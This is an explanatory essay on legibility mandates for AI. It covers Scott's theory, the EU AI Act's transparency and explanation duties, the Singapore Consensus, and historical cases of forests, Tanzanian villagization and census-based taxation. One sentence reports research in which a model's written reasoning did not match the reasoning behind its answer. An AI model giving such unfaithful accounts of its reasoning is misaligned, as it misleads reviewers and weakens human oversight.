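# Requiring AI to be legible: benefits, hidden costs and the historical record

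## What does it mean to demand that AI be legible?

Legibility is the degree to which an outside overseer can read, compare and act on a system from a simplified description of it. The term comes from the study of government, where it covers tools such as surnames, censuses and land registers. Lawmakers now want something similar from artificial intelligence, and they require developers to make AI systems interpretable, build them to common standards, or open them to audit. Such a rule is a legibility mandate. Supporters argue that people can't supervise a system that nobody can read. Critics worry that a system simple enough to read may work less well, or break more easily, than the one it replaced. Governments have been making complicated things readable for several centuries, so there is a historical record to argue from.

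Suppose a bank's machine-learning model refuses an application for a personal loan. The applicant wants to know why, and what would have to be different next time, such as less debt, a longer job history, or a corrected credit file. An examiner from the public authority that supervises the bank cares less about one refusal than about how the model performs over a hundred thousand applications, what data the bank trained it on, who approved the last update, and whether the records would let someone else check all this. Legislators cannot visit every lender, so it helps them if all lenders report the same facts in the same form.

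One document explaining a loan decision will rarely satisfy the applicant, the examiner and the legislator. "Debts too high relative to income" might help the applicant but is close to useless to the examiner, who might learn more from the full decision log, which the applicant could hardly use. The bank has also already made the applicant legible, as the legislator now wants to make the bank. It reduced a person to a few dozen numbers and left out whatever did not fit, such as a brother's promise to cover the payments.

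### Scott's idea of legibility

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott used "legible" to describe a society that its government can understand. Early modern officials knew very little about who their subjects were, what they owned or what their fields yielded. Local people knew these things, but in forms that made sense only locally. Over several centuries, states replaced those forms with standard ones that a stranger in the capital could read.

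Surnames are an example. In *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), an essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound, Scott describes how Florence tried in 1427 to record the name, wealth, land and age of everyone in its territory. Most Tuscans had no family name, since "Luigi, son of Paulo, son of Giovanni" was enough for the neighbours. A third of households in the city declared a second name, compared with a fifth in the secondary towns and a tenth in the countryside, so surnames were rarer roughly where the administration had less reach. Measures such as the bushel and the ell could also vary from place to place, and even with who was trading, which made it hard for an official to add up the grain of two districts. To make property legible, a cadastral survey (a map and list of plots for tax purposes) assigns each plot to a taxable owner, however the village had shared it.

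The older arrangements were orderly to those who used them. People in Durham, Connecticut, call the road to Guilford the Guilford Road, and people in Guilford call the same road the Durham Road. Several other nearby towns also have a Durham Road. These names work well until someone injured in a car crash has to tell an ambulance dispatcher where to go. The state calls the road Route 77, and Scott's essay is clear that this name is better for the dispatcher.

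Scott criticizes high modernism rather than legibility in general. High modernism is his term for excessive confidence that experts can redesign society or nature from a simplified plan. Such planners overlook metis, a Greek word he uses for practical, local knowledge that people gain by experience and find hard to write down as rules. He gives the example of a work-to-rule strike, in which workers can bring a factory almost to a halt by following the rulebook to the letter and doing nothing more, because production depends on improvisations that the rulebook doesn't contain.

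Scott argues that the worst disasters, such as forced collectivization, require four conditions. The state has simplified society in order to administer it; high-modernist ideology shapes its ambitions; the government is authoritarian and willing to use force; and civil society is too weak to resist. He calls the simplifications on their own "the unremarkable tools of modern statecraft", as necessary to public health and poor relief as to repression. He also denies admiring local custom uncritically, and he thinks that large firms simplify as ruthlessly as states do. Making AI more legible is therefore not enough to place a rule among Scott's failures, of which the best known is the planned, single-species forest.

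### Why a model can be open and still unreadable

AI is hard to make legible partly because developers don't write a trained model's rules by hand. When a bank writes a lending rule by hand, such as refusing applicants whose monthly debt payments exceed 40 percent of income, anyone can read the rule, predict what it will do and object to it. The amended text of the EU's AI Act, which the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines an AI system as one that "infers" from its input how to generate outputs, and describes training as fitting "learnable parameters".

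In outline, fitting starts when a programmer sets up a general formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and gives them arbitrary starting values. The computer runs the formula on past loans whose outcome the bank knows, measures the error in its predictions, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. By the end, the formula predicts defaults fairly well, and no person has chosen any of its numbers.

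Some formulas stay readable after this treatment. In a simple scoring model the result is

score = w₀ + w₁ × income + w₂ × debt + w₃ × years in job,

and each weight w has a plain meaning: it is the number of points that one more unit of income, or debt, adds or takes away. This is an interpretable model, one simple enough that a person can follow the whole rule it applies.

A neural network stacks such sums in layers. Each unit in a layer computes

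h = max(0, b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

and passes the result on to every unit in the next layer. The "max" matters, because a unit contributes nothing until its sum rises above zero. An extra €100 of monthly income can therefore change the result for one applicant and do nothing for another who differs only in age of account. A small network with 50 inputs, two layers of 200 units and one output has 10,200 + 40,200 + 201 = 50,601 parameters. Large language models have billions.

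Suppose the bank publishes all 50,601 parameters. Anyone with a laptop can now reproduce every decision exactly, so in that sense the bank is hiding nothing. But no single parameter stands for "too much debt", and reading the list will not show which kinds of applicant the model tends to refuse. People call this a black-box model, which is slightly misleading because its parameters may be public. A legibility mandate has to require more than disclosure, because disclosure alone does not provide a description short enough for a person to hold in mind.

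### Three different demands

Interpretability is the demand closest to the applicant's. The person affected, or the loan officer who has to act on the output, should be able to follow why the system gave the answer it did. This demand simplifies the path from inputs to answer. A bank can comply by switching to an interpretable model, such as a scorecard of eight questions with points for each, which changes the system itself. Or it can leave its black-box model unchanged and add a post-hoc explanation, a simplified account of the decision that it produces after building the model. A common technique is to make many slightly altered versions of the application and report which changes moved the score most.

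The legislator wants standardization, meaning that different developers use the same categories, tests, formats or methods, so that a reader who knows none of the systems well can still compare them. Standardization leaves out the differences between systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a recent amendment to the AI Act, gives a small example. It assigns codes to types of AI so that authorities can specify which types each certification body may assess. Symbolic and expert systems have one code, and machine-learning systems that process text have another. Agents, the AI systems that plan and act by themselves, share a catch-all code with other "emerging AI technologies". Assigning a code to a system doesn't affect the system itself, but the Act also relies on technical standards that do, because they prescribe how to build or test it.

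The examiner needs auditability. An audit is an examination of a system or its developer against stated criteria by someone other than the builder. It relies on a simplified history of the system, in the form of logs, test results and version records. The bank may have to keep more records, but it can leave the decision rule as it is. An auditor can pass a model that no one understands, provided its error rates are acceptable and the records are complete. A bank can also fail an audit with a scorecard simple enough for a child to follow, if it kept no record of which version was in force in March.

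### Describing a system and remaking it

These demands differ most in whether a developer can meet them by describing its existing system or must build a different one. For the lender, the test is whether every applicant gets the same decision after the bank complies as before.

If a short rule, *g*, imitates the bank's black-box model, *f*, and agrees with it on 95 percent of 100,000 applications, the two disagree on 5,000. If the bank keeps deciding with *f* but gives applicants *g* as the explanation, no decision changes, but those 5,000 people receive an explanation that implies the opposite outcome. If the bank decides with *g* instead, every explanation is accurate, but the same 5,000 people get a different decision. As long as the two rules disagree, the bank cannot combine the decisions of *f* with the simplicity of *g*. Whether the new decisions are worse is an empirical question,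 and *g* may predict repayment as well as *f* did.

Historically, it has been hard to describe things without also remaking them. Scott compares state simplifications to abridged maps, except that officials have the power to make the territory resemble the map. Once the law recognises only the owners in the land register, the register determines who owns land instead of just recording it. Even a measurement that doesn't itself alter its object can have this effect if money depends on it. France once taxed houses by their doors and windows, which an assessor could count from the street. Scott reports in his essay that peasants responded by building and renovating houses with as few openings as possible.

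Remaking something can also plainly improve it, as in one of Scott's analogies, the beehive. Each colony in the old straw hives arranged its comb differently, so collecting honey usually meant driving off the bees and often destroying the colony. The modern hive has removable frames and a screen that keeps the queen, and therefore the brood, out of the honey. A beekeeper can inspect the colony, judge how much honey it has made and leave enough for the winter. The hive was rebuilt for the beekeeper's convenience and is better for it, at least from his point of view. Scott does not want to push the analogy far, and it would be unwise to rely on it for AI.

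### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the most detailed legibility mandate for AI. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including scoring individuals' creditworthiness, so it covers the loan model. Annex I covers AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices. *Obligations on providers*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, sets out the duties of the companies that develop high-risk systems. The right to an explanation binds the companies that use them ("deployers", here the bank) and appears in *Article 86*, in the online edition of the Act from the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk.

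| Duty | Main reader | Describe or remake? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Art. 11) | Authorities and certification bodies | Describe |
| Automatic logs, kept at least six months (Art. 12) | Whoever investigates afterwards | Add recording; the decision rule can stay |
| Information for deployers (Art. 13) | The bank | Unclear from the wording |
| Human oversight (Art. 14) | The staff who supervise the system | Change the controls and the procedure around the model |
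| Explanation of individual decisions (Art. 86) | The applicant | Describe |

The EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that their operation is "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" (*Article 13*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The article does not prescribe an interpretable model, although a duty about design could be read as a duty to make the model itself interpretable. *Recital 72*, on the same site, supports that reading. It gives the opacity and complexity of some AI systems as the reason for the requirement, and calls for designs that let deployers understand how the system works. But Article 13 requires only an "appropriate" type and degree of transparency, along with instructions for use, so a provider could plausibly comply with a black box, a post-hoc explanation tool and a good manual. How much the article demands in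 practice will depend on technical standards and on the authorities that enforce it.

The bank must explain to the applicant the role the AI system played in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, but the applicant has no right to inspect the model. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for the article, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must be good enough for a person to challenge the decision effectively. This standard is stricter than readability, because a clear explanation can still give no grounds for an appeal. The bank must also tell people that it is using high-risk AI in decisions about them, as Taylor Wessing notes in *Obligations on deployers*, and without that notice few applicants would know to ask for an explanation.

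Most of this does not yet apply. In July 2026 the EU adopted the amending regulation mentioned above, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, sixteen months later than planned, and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, a year later than planned. The EU says it did this partly because the technical standards and the national bodies that were to assess compliance were late. Firms therefore faced a duty to make their systems legible before anyone had settled how.

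Formally, the right to an explanation in Article 86 already applies. The Omnibus did not postpone the chapter that contains it, and *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, confirms that the Act's general starting date remains 2 August 2026. But the right covers only decisions that rest on high-risk systems, and the articles that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Until then, it is hard to say what a refused applicant could do with Article 86.

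A system already on the market when the duties begin falls under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. This gives a private bank with a working model some reason, presumably unintended, to leave its design alone.

The Omnibus also strengthened the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises certain AI systems directly. The office may order companies to give it access to those systems and explain them, and it may appoint outside auditors. If a company's explanations during an inspection are wrong or incomplete, the European Union can impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily income or worldwide annual turnover until the company corrects them. A developer can meet this requirement for a scorecard, because a correct and complete explanation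 exists, but may not have one for a large neural network.

### Legibility as a stated aim

Until recently, writers on AI policy talked about transparency or explainability, and the word "legibility" was used mostly by Scott's readers. In May 2026 Singapore convened researchers, companies and government institutes for a second international meeting on AI safety. The meeting produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), which has more than a hundred contributors from 13 countries. A companion report on AI agents lists legibility as the ninth of ten principles for managing their risks. The main report describes itself as a scientific consensus and not a policy document, so it isn't binding, but it shows what a fairly broad group of specialists now considers normal to ask for.

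The companion report distinguishes legibility from auditability, its third principle. An agent is auditable if authorised people can reconstruct and verify what it did, both during the task and afterwards. It is legible if people can understand its planning, its choice of tools and its intermediate reasoning. For auditability, developers should log inputs, tool calls, outputs and rejected plans, and the companies that deploy agents should protect those logs against tampering. For legibility, Bengio and colleagues want an interface that turns these logs into a coherent account, because an opaque list of actions does little to help a reviewer. For example, if an agent that books travel for a company made four hundred tool calls in an afternoon, a perfect record of them would be auditable, but hardly anyone would read it.

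Scott would have counted both principles as legibility, since both let an outsider inspect the system through a simplified record. The Singapore usage is narrower and is close to what others call interpretability, a term with its own problems. The US standards agency NIST, which Bengio and colleagues quote, uses "explainability" for an account of a system's mechanisms and "interpretability" for the meaning of its output given the system's purpose. By those definitions, the refused applicant mostly wants interpretability, and an engineer looking for a fault wants explainability.

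The intended readers have also changed. In Scott's histories the reader is an official, and the people on the map seldom benefit from being easier to find. The Singapore principle lists deployers, operators, users and "affected external parties" as readers, and they are meant to read a machine that a company built. This considerably changes who benefits from legibility, but the simplified account can still be false. Bengio and colleagues cite research by the AI company Anthropic in which the reasoning a model wrote out did not always match the reasoning behind its answer. A reviewer can therefore find an agent's account easy to follow and still be misled about why it acted.

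## What happened when states simplified forests and villages?

Scott tells the story of the German forest, which he calls a parable, in a few pages before turning to larger and bloodier projects, including the resettlement of Tanzania's farmers in the 1970s. Foresters and economists have studied both cases with their own data, and their findings don't fully match his account of either.

### Counting the trees

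In the late eighteenth century the rulers of Prussia and Saxony relied on their forests for revenue, and their officials noticed that wood was running short. They worried about losing income and that peasants might start poaching firewood on a large scale. The usual way to manage a forest was crude. If trees took a hundred years to mature, foresters divided the forest into a hundred roughly equal plots and felled one each year, assuming that equal areas held equal amounts of wood. Income was hard to predict because the maps were poor and the big trees grew unevenly.

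Better planning required an inventory. Scott describes how Johann Gottlieb Beckmann counted the trees of each size in a surveyed sample plot. His assistants walked across it side by side, carrying nails in five colours, one for each size, and tagged every tree with a nail of the right colour. Beckmann then only had to count the nails left over. If the assistants set out with 500 red nails and came back with 380, the plot held 120 trees of the size marked in red.

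The next step was to convert trees into wood. Mathematicians started from the volume of a cone,

V = ⅓ × π × r² × h,

where r is the radius of the trunk at its base and h is its height. By this formula a trunk 40 centimetres across and 24 metres tall contains about one cubic metre. They calculated such a figure for a standard tree (the *Normalbaum*) of each size, and checked it against real trees. If the red trees match the example and the plot represents a hundredth of the forest, 120 red trees imply 12,000 cubic metres in the whole forest, and a price turns that into expected revenue. Foresters then compiled yield tables, which listed the wood to expect from trees of a given size and age under normal growing conditions. With a table and a few field tests, an official could estimate a forest's output years ahead.

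The survey did not harm the forest, apart from the nails used to mark the trees. Its tables left out the fodder, thatch, resin and medicinal bark that villagers collected, because these produced no revenue, but villagers could still collect them.

### Planting a forest to match the tables

After describing the existing forest, the foresters planted one that was easier to describe. They cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species, often to one, and planted trees of the same age in straight rows. An inexperienced crew could then work from written instructions, and timber merchants could buy logs of uniform size. Foresters could also run something close to an experiment, because two neighbouring stands might differ only in how much fertiliser they received.

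Norway spruce became the standard tree because it was hardy, grew fast and sold well. Foresters had first used it to restore overexploited mixed woods, but the first crop was so profitable that few went back to mixed planting. Scott reports that the new forests reversed the decline in the wood supply and raised the return on the land. Peasants lost grazing, food and medicines almost at once. The owners' success lasted a full rotation, the time it takes to grow and harvest a crop of trees, which could be eighty years. By the end of the nineteenth century, German methods had spread to France, the United States and British India.

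According to Scott, the trouble became obvious only after foresters had planted a second crop of conifers. The first crop had apparently lived off soil that the old mixed forest had built up slowly. Foresters had removed the dead wood and undergrowth that would have renewed that soil, along with the habitat of many helpful insects and birds. Pests that specialise in spruce had plenty of food, and storms could flatten a whole stand of equal height. German foresters responded with nest boxes for the missing birds and artificially raised ant colonies, which local schoolchildren looked after, but they kept planting a single species.

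### How much of the decline did anyone measure?

Scott puts the damage at a production loss of 20 to 30 percent. He is quoting another author, who infers the figure from a drop of one or two quality grades over two or three generations of pure spruce. Scott did not compare harvest records himself, and his account of the early gains also relies on other people's research.

There is measured evidence of a decline. The forestry scientist Evans traces the concern to a 1923 report, which found significant areas of second- and third-rotation spruce in Saxony growing poorly. But Evans's review of plantations worldwide found very few demonstrable and widespread declines in yield, apart from damage from pollution and disease. *Biological Sustainability of Productivity in Successive Rotations*, a review for the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), found hard evidence on successive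 rotations in only four major studies. FAO concludes that later investigations of German spruce did not confirm an extensive problem, and that European forests were generally growing faster at the time of the review than fifty years earlier.

Faster growth doesn't prove that monoculture is harmless, because nitrogen from polluted air, a longer growing season or better seedlings could each hide a loss of soil fertility. FAO's account of Australia and New Zealand also records a significant second-rotation decline in radiata pine, so repeated planting can evidently exhaust some sites. But the measurements don't support the impression that German forestry as a whole collapsed after one good crop. Scott's use of the word *Waldsterben* ("forest death") adds to that impression, although the word became famous in the 1980s for damage that Germans attributed mainly to air pollution. The planted forests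 also often replaced woods that earlier felling had degraded, so comparing them with untouched forest is unfair.

Since 2018, drought and bark beetles have killed spruce across large parts of Central Europe, and forest owners now have to replant on a large scale. Some people see this as confirming the parable. Beetles in a pure spruce stand can move from one host tree to the next, and foresters had planted much of the spruce in warm lowlands outside its natural range. Others blame the weather, noting that the droughts also damaged beech, a native broadleaf that would otherwise grow on many of these sites. The explanations are compatible, since a drought can weaken every tree in a region while the beetles kill mainly one species. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare pure and mixed stands on similar soils in the same dry years.

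Forest managers disagree more about what to do next than about the climate. Most accept that mixed stands with trees of several ages would cope better. Those who grow timber for sale still tend to favour conifers, including spruce, while those who manage forests for conservation and recreation want to leave more to natural regrowth. Moving away from spruce is expensive because the timber industry built its processing plants for softwood.

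### A rational forester who hated monocultures

Henrik Hesselman (1874–1943) is a difficult case for Scott's view that monoculture follows more or less naturally from foresters' rational outlook. He spent his career at the Swedish Institute of Experimental Forestry, whose purpose was to solve problems hindering "rational forest management", and became its director. He wanted high yields for industry and helped set up Sweden's national forest inventory.

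In 1905 Hesselman called for a "fully rational" treatment of Sweden's wood meadows. He meant growing species such as ash, oak, maple, alder and elm together, according to each one's need for light and nutrients. After touring the Continent in 1921, he contrasted "mathematical" forest management, which he thought produced lifeless and unprofitable rows of identical trees, with a "biological" kind that started from the soil. He called the pure conifer plantations on old beech land in southern Sweden "abominations".

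His objection was about yields. He believed that pure conifer stands formed a poor layer of humus, and that beech leaves improved it much as manure improves a field. Within Sweden, he recommended clearcutting only in the northern forests, where he thought sunlight would stimulate soil bacteria to release nitrogen. Foresters in the German-speaking countries had been making similar criticisms since the 1870s and 1880s.

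Scientific forestry therefore had critics who shared its aims and used its methods, and they noticed the problem fairly early, given that the trees take eighty years to grow. They were only partly successful. German foresters put mixed planting into practice in the 1920s and 1930s, at least on some scale, but Sweden still turned strongly towards monocultures after the Second World War, when machines and fertiliser had changed what was practical.

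### Moving the farmers of Tanzania

The second case involves people, and much more force. Julius Nyerere led Tanzania after independence in 1961. In 1967 the country had about 12 million inhabitants from more than 120 ethnic groups (Carlitz, Morjaria and colleagues, 2025, *State Building in a Diverse Society*). Nearly all of them lived in the countryside, mostly in scattered hamlets that were expensive to supply with schools, clinics and clean water. Under his policy of *ujamaa*, roughly "familyhood" in Swahili, Nyerere planned to gather them in villages where they would farm together with modern methods and use the surplus to pay for services. He also wanted to give them a shared national identity, so the government nationalised the schools and introduced political education.

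Nyerere first tried to persuade farmers to move, but many were reluctant, and in 1973 the government turned to general coercion. *Land Reform, Property Rights and Private Investment* (Makamu, 2016) describes houses on fire, roofs torn off, and doors and windows removed. By Makamu's figures, about eleven million people moved in the next two years, most of them no more than five miles. The new villages had a standard layout, in which each household had two acres for a house and garden around a central area with space for a school, a dispensary and a water supply. The farm blocks were further out, and the authorities decided which crop each block would grow.

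Official figures put more than 80 percent of Tanzania's rural population in registered villages by the end of 1976, but the register is somewhat suspect. Lal (2012), in *Self-Reliance and the State*, studied Mtwara, a south-eastern region that officials celebrated for its progress. In 1969 it accounted for 333 of the mainland's 476 ujamaa villages, but some of these were existing settlements that officials had recorded as new ones without asking anyone to move. People who did move in the early years usually went a short distance and kept working their old farms, especially their cashew trees. Party youth and militia members forced the rest into settlements of at least 250 households later, between 1973 and 1975.

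### What happened to the farms

Little communal farming took place. By 1979 about 90 percent of farmers had moved, according to Makamu, but communal plots supplied only 5 percent of the country's agricultural output. The political scientist Leander Schneider's book *Government of Development*, as summarised by the politics site Good Authority, describes further damage. The moves disrupted production, and the loss of houses, land and infrastructure contributed to a food crisis. The new settlements also put more pressure on the land, which helped exhaust the soil.

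It is harder to say how much of the crisis the villages caused. Drought struck parts of the country in the main years of forced resettlement, and war with Uganda and an international debt crisis followed within a few years. National harvest figures would combine the effects of all these events with those of the villages.

Makamu used surveys from 2008, 2010 and 2012 to compare farms in villages that the campaign had created with farms in other villages. Yields did not differ substantially, which counts against the idea that resettlement permanently ruined farming. The right to sell a plot or borrow against it was about 10 percentage points more common among landowners in the resettled villages, and women's land rights were 3.7 points higher. Makamu attributes this unexpected result of a socialist programme to the plots that households received in the new villages, where clan heads had previously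 allocated the land. The comparison is not an experiment, and the villages that officials created may have differed from the others in ways the surveys don't record. The surveys also can't show what people ate in 1975.

Lal objects to Scott's reading for a different reason. Scott presents villagization as an attempt to make people easier to control, but Lal thinks this leaves out what ujamaa promised and how differently people experienced it. Some of the elderly villagers Lal interviewed in 2008 remembered the use of force. Some women remembered being afraid when they lived alone beside their fields, and were glad to have neighbours who came when they shouted. Others had expected services that never arrived, and one man recalled receiving fertiliser that nobody in the village understood. Interviews in three villages, more than thirty years later, can't establish which experience was typical,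 but they make it hard to describe the whole programme as a search for control.

### What happened to the schoolchildren

Nyerere seems to have come closer to his other aim, national unity. Carlitz and colleagues compared heavily villagized districts with lightly villagized ones. They also compared generations within districts, because the two groups of districts may have differed before the policy began.

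Political education started in the fourth year of primary school. People born between 1960 and 1971 were therefore young enough to receive it while the policy ran, from 1970 to 1981, and people born between 1948 and 1959 were too old. From the 1978 census the researchers knew what share of each district's rural population lived in registered villages. In simplified form, their estimate is

effect = (younger − older, where villagization was high) − (younger − older, where villagization was low).

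The subtraction inside the brackets removes any tendency for people in one district to feel more Tanzanian at every age, and the subtraction between the brackets removes any tendency for younger people to feel more Tanzanian everywhere. The remainder measures the policy's effect, provided that the gap between generations would have been the same in both kinds of district without the policy. Nobody can observe that directly, but Carlitz and colleagues checked people who went to school well before or well after the policy and found no sign of diverging trends.

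Carlitz and colleagues applied the method to 849 people in 52 districts, who had told interviewers in 2005 or 2008 whether they felt more Tanzanian or more a member of their ethnic group. In the cohort schooled under the policy, an increase in villagization of 8 percentage points, or one standard deviation (a measure of how widely values typically spread), raised national identity by 0.23 standard deviations. That is about 0.05 on a scale from 0 (only ethnic) to 1 (only Tanzanian). They also extrapolate to a district with no villagization, which makes the effect look far larger, but even the least villagized district in their data had 52 percent of its rural people in registered villages.

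The effect was not detectable among people who had not completed primary school. People outside the schooled cohort also felt no more Tanzanian in heavily villagized districts than elsewhere. Resettlement alone therefore seems to have done little to strengthen national identity, and Carlitz and colleagues attribute the effect to the combination of resettlement and the new curriculum. They note that Mozambique and Ethiopia also forced people into villages, and that sustained conflict and the fall of the ruling party followed in both countries.

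The unity had a political downside. The schooled cohort was more likely to say that citizens should respect authority rather than question their leaders, and to see the government as a parent. Its members also seemed more willing to accept one-party rule and less likely to join others in raising an issue, though those two estimates are imprecise. Carlitz and colleagues interpret the pattern as a weaker demand for democratic accountability. They found no rise in trust between ethnic groups.

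These results concern attitudes that people reported more than twenty years after the policy ended, not harvests. The cohort design would be a poor way to study food production even with perfect crop records. A failed harvest hurts a twelve-year-old and a twenty-two-year-old neighbour in the same year, so comparing generations cancels out most of the effect. The study did include economic outcomes, and the schooled cohort had lower income and wealth. It is good evidence that ujamaa helped to build a nation, but it provides none that the policy worked for farming.

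### Were all four conditions necessary?

Scott groups Tanzania with Soviet collectivization and China's Great Leap Forward, and attributes such episodes to four conditions, writing that "all four are necessary for a full-fledged disaster". Legibility, or administrative ordering, gives a state the capacity to remake society. High-modernist ideology provides the desire to do so, authoritarian rule provides the will to use force, and a weak civil society is unable to resist.

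Scott isn't entirely consistent about his list of conditions. *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010), an essay on his book, quotes a later passage that lists only three, with a single ambition to impose administrative order replacing the first two. Legibility is then no longer a separate condition, which matters to anyone who wants to use Scott's theory to argue against legibility in particular.

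The German forest is at least consistent with his claim. Officials simplified it boldly, but people living nearby defied the plan by continuing to graze animals and take firewood. The result was lost timber and livelihoods, but not mass death.

Soviet collectivization easily meets all four conditions. From 1929 the government forced peasants into collective farms, deported many who resisted, and requisitioned grain for the cities and for export. Peasants slaughtered much of their livestock rather than hand it over, and millions of people died in the famine of 1932–33. The collective farms performed badly, but officials could find and take grain from them much more easily than from millions of separate households. Legibility therefore served the state's purpose and contributed to the famine.

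*A review of Seeing Like a State in six tweets* objects that Scott's list of four conditions is like an explanation of wildfires that names dry brush, a long drought, strong winds and a committed arsonist. The arsonist is authoritarian government, which the critic thinks Scott should have blamed first. The objection is strong, because any large scheme to redesign a society involves, almost by definition, some simplification and some confidence in the plan. Most of the variation in how much harm such schemes do must therefore come from something else. Tanzania and the Soviet Union also had all four conditions, so we can't tell from either case what would have happened with only three.

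The objection is weaker against Scott's explanation of why such plans fail. He uses the four conditions to explain how governments come to impose the plans, and argues separately that the plans fail because they leave out practical knowledge that production depends on. Coercion explains why Tanzanian farmers moved, but it doesn't by itself explain why communal plots produced so little afterward.

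The findings of Carlitz and colleagues also complicate the fourth condition. In Scott's account, war, revolution or economic collapse often weakens civil society before the planners begin. In Tanzania, the policy itself seems to have left a generation less inclined to question its leaders. If so, carrying out a plan can weaken the opposition that might have corrected it.

The cases support a short list of failure modes, though not all equally well:

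- An omitted variable turns out to matter. The yield tables covered saleable wood and ignored the soil life that helped to produce it. Tanzania's planners took too little account of the farms that people already had.
- The damage is delayed. Foresters could judge a second crop of spruce only decades after planting the first. Measurements support this for particular sites, but not for German forestry as a whole.
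- Local knowledge goes to waste. Tanzanian officials chose the crop for each block of land, whatever the farmers knew about it. Most families moved only a few miles, so it's unclear how much of their knowledge became useless.
- There is no channel for correction. Hesselman could condemn monocultures in print and go on to run the institute. A Tanzanian farmer who refused to move could lose the roof of the house, and a Soviet one could be on a train to Siberia.

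## When has making things visible to the state helped?

Scott chose his cases because they had failed, so they show how simplification can go wrong but not how often it does. To estimate how often, researchers have to compare governments that know a lot about their populations with governments that know little, including those where nothing memorable happened.

### Rounded ages as a measure of legibility

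The political scientists Melissa Lee and Nan Zhang measure how much a state knows about its people by looking at errors in the ages its census records. The actual number of people changes smoothly from one age to the next, so there should be nearly as many 41-year-olds as 40-year-olds. Some censuses show what demographers call age heaping, with far more people recorded as 40 than as 41 because many gave a round number or the census-taker guessed.

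Lee and Zhang (2013) argue in *The Art of Counting the Governed* that people learn their exact age largely through dealing with the state. They need it to vote, enrol in school or claim a pension, and a birth certificate helps them keep track of it. In Soviet Central Asia, exact age became important, especially for women, only after the authorities required proof of it to marry legally.

The simplest measure of heaping is the Whipple index:

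W = 100 × (number of ages ending in 0 or 5) ÷ (one-fifth of all ages).

If 1,000 people report their age, about 200 of the answers should end in 0 or 5. If 320 do, the index is 160. Lee and Zhang prefer the Myers index, which uses all ten final digits. In outline it is

M = ½ × (|s₀ − 10| + |s₁ − 10| + … + |s₉ − 10|),

where s₀ is the percentage of ages ending in 0, and so on, after a correction for the fact that older people are fewer. It runs from 0 to 90 and gives, roughly, the smallest percentage of people whose final digit must be wrong. Knowt's *Lee, Zhang*, a set of study notes on the pair's 2017 article, reports scores for 370 censuses. Canada scored 0.18 in 1991, and Pakistan scored about 46 in 1973.

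Lee and Zhang found that provinces with more accurate records of people's ages collected more income tax, even after allowing for regional income, distance from the capital, population density and terrain. Across up to 111 countries, more accurate age records were also associated with lower infant mortality, higher literacy and more children in primary school. For Kenya in the 2000s, an improvement of one standard deviation in accuracy corresponds to about 17 fewer infant deaths per 1,000 births.

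Lee and Zhang call these results suggestive rather than causal, and the literacy result is especially hard to interpret. Schools teach people to work out their age, so literacy may make the census more accurate, rather than a more accurate census raising literacy. A'Hearn, Delfino and Nuvolari note that economic historians usually treat age heaping as a sign of poor numeracy, while political scientists tend to treat it as a sign of a weak state. Age heaping probably reflects some of both.

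### Does information bring in taxes?

Taxation is a better test because it is clearer why the information should matter. *No taxation without informational foundation* (vom Hau, Peres-Cajías and Soifer, 2023) used Lee and Zhang's legibility scores for the decades from 1980 to 2010. It found that one standard deviation more legibility went with 6.5 percentage points more tax revenue as a share of GDP, or 3.1 points with controls for income, democracy, population density and terrain. The results were broadly similar with other measures, including the index in *The Lay of the Land* (Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues, 2019), which is based on censuses, statistical yearbooks, registers and statistical agencies in 85 states.

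Vom Hau and colleagues found no significant link between legibility and revenue from natural resources, which makes sense, since a government can tax an oil field without knowing who lives nearby. They also found no link with personal income tax, which is harder to explain because a government needs to know a lot about individuals to collect it. They suggest this is because the tax brings in little across much of the developing world.

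In their history of Chile, a census in the 1830s reached only about half of the country's administrative units, and a land survey registered some 12,000 properties. Chile then opened a statistics office with a handful of staff, who relied heavily on parish records. Assessors eventually valued more than 43,000 properties, and revenue from internal taxes grew almost fortyfold between 1840 and 1875. Large landowners came to support the collection of statistics because they wanted more predictable commodity prices. This sequence is consistent with the theory but doesn't prove it, because Chile also had commodity booms.

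Colonial Mexico is closer to an experiment. The Spanish Crown had left much of the territory to holders of *encomiendas*, who could demand tribute and labour from local people in return for keeping order and collecting revenue. Salaried officials would have been easier to dismiss, but if one sent little money, the Crown couldn't tell whether the year had been bad or the official had been idle. *Fiscal Legibility and State Development* (Garfias and Sellars, 2021) models the Crown's information as a signal about local conditions that is right with probability *q*. At *q* = 0.5 the signal is no better than a coin toss, so dismissing officials based on it would be arbitrary. As *q* approaches 1, the threat of dismissal becomes credible, and the ruler can pay officials less and keep more of the revenue.

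In the 1550s, a new refining process suddenly made silver production easier for the Crown to observe. The process used mercury in a known ratio to the silver it produced, and the Crown had a monopoly on mercury, so it could estimate each district's silver output from mercury sales. In their 2021 draft, Garfias and Sellars found that the share of encomiendas that passed to direct rule rose by about 15 percentage points more in mining districts than elsewhere. The new process also made silver cheaper to refine, so the Crown may have wanted tighter control of these districts because they had become richer. To test this, Garfias and Sellars looked at cochineal, a dye that also became more profitable but gave the Crown no new way to observe production. They found no similar shift towards direct rule.

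The published version, which Garfias and Sellars summarise in *Fiscal legibility and state development*, adds that the Crown later placed more post offices in the affected areas. This is strong evidence that information helped the Crown govern directly, but it does not show whether the people who paid the tribute were any better off.

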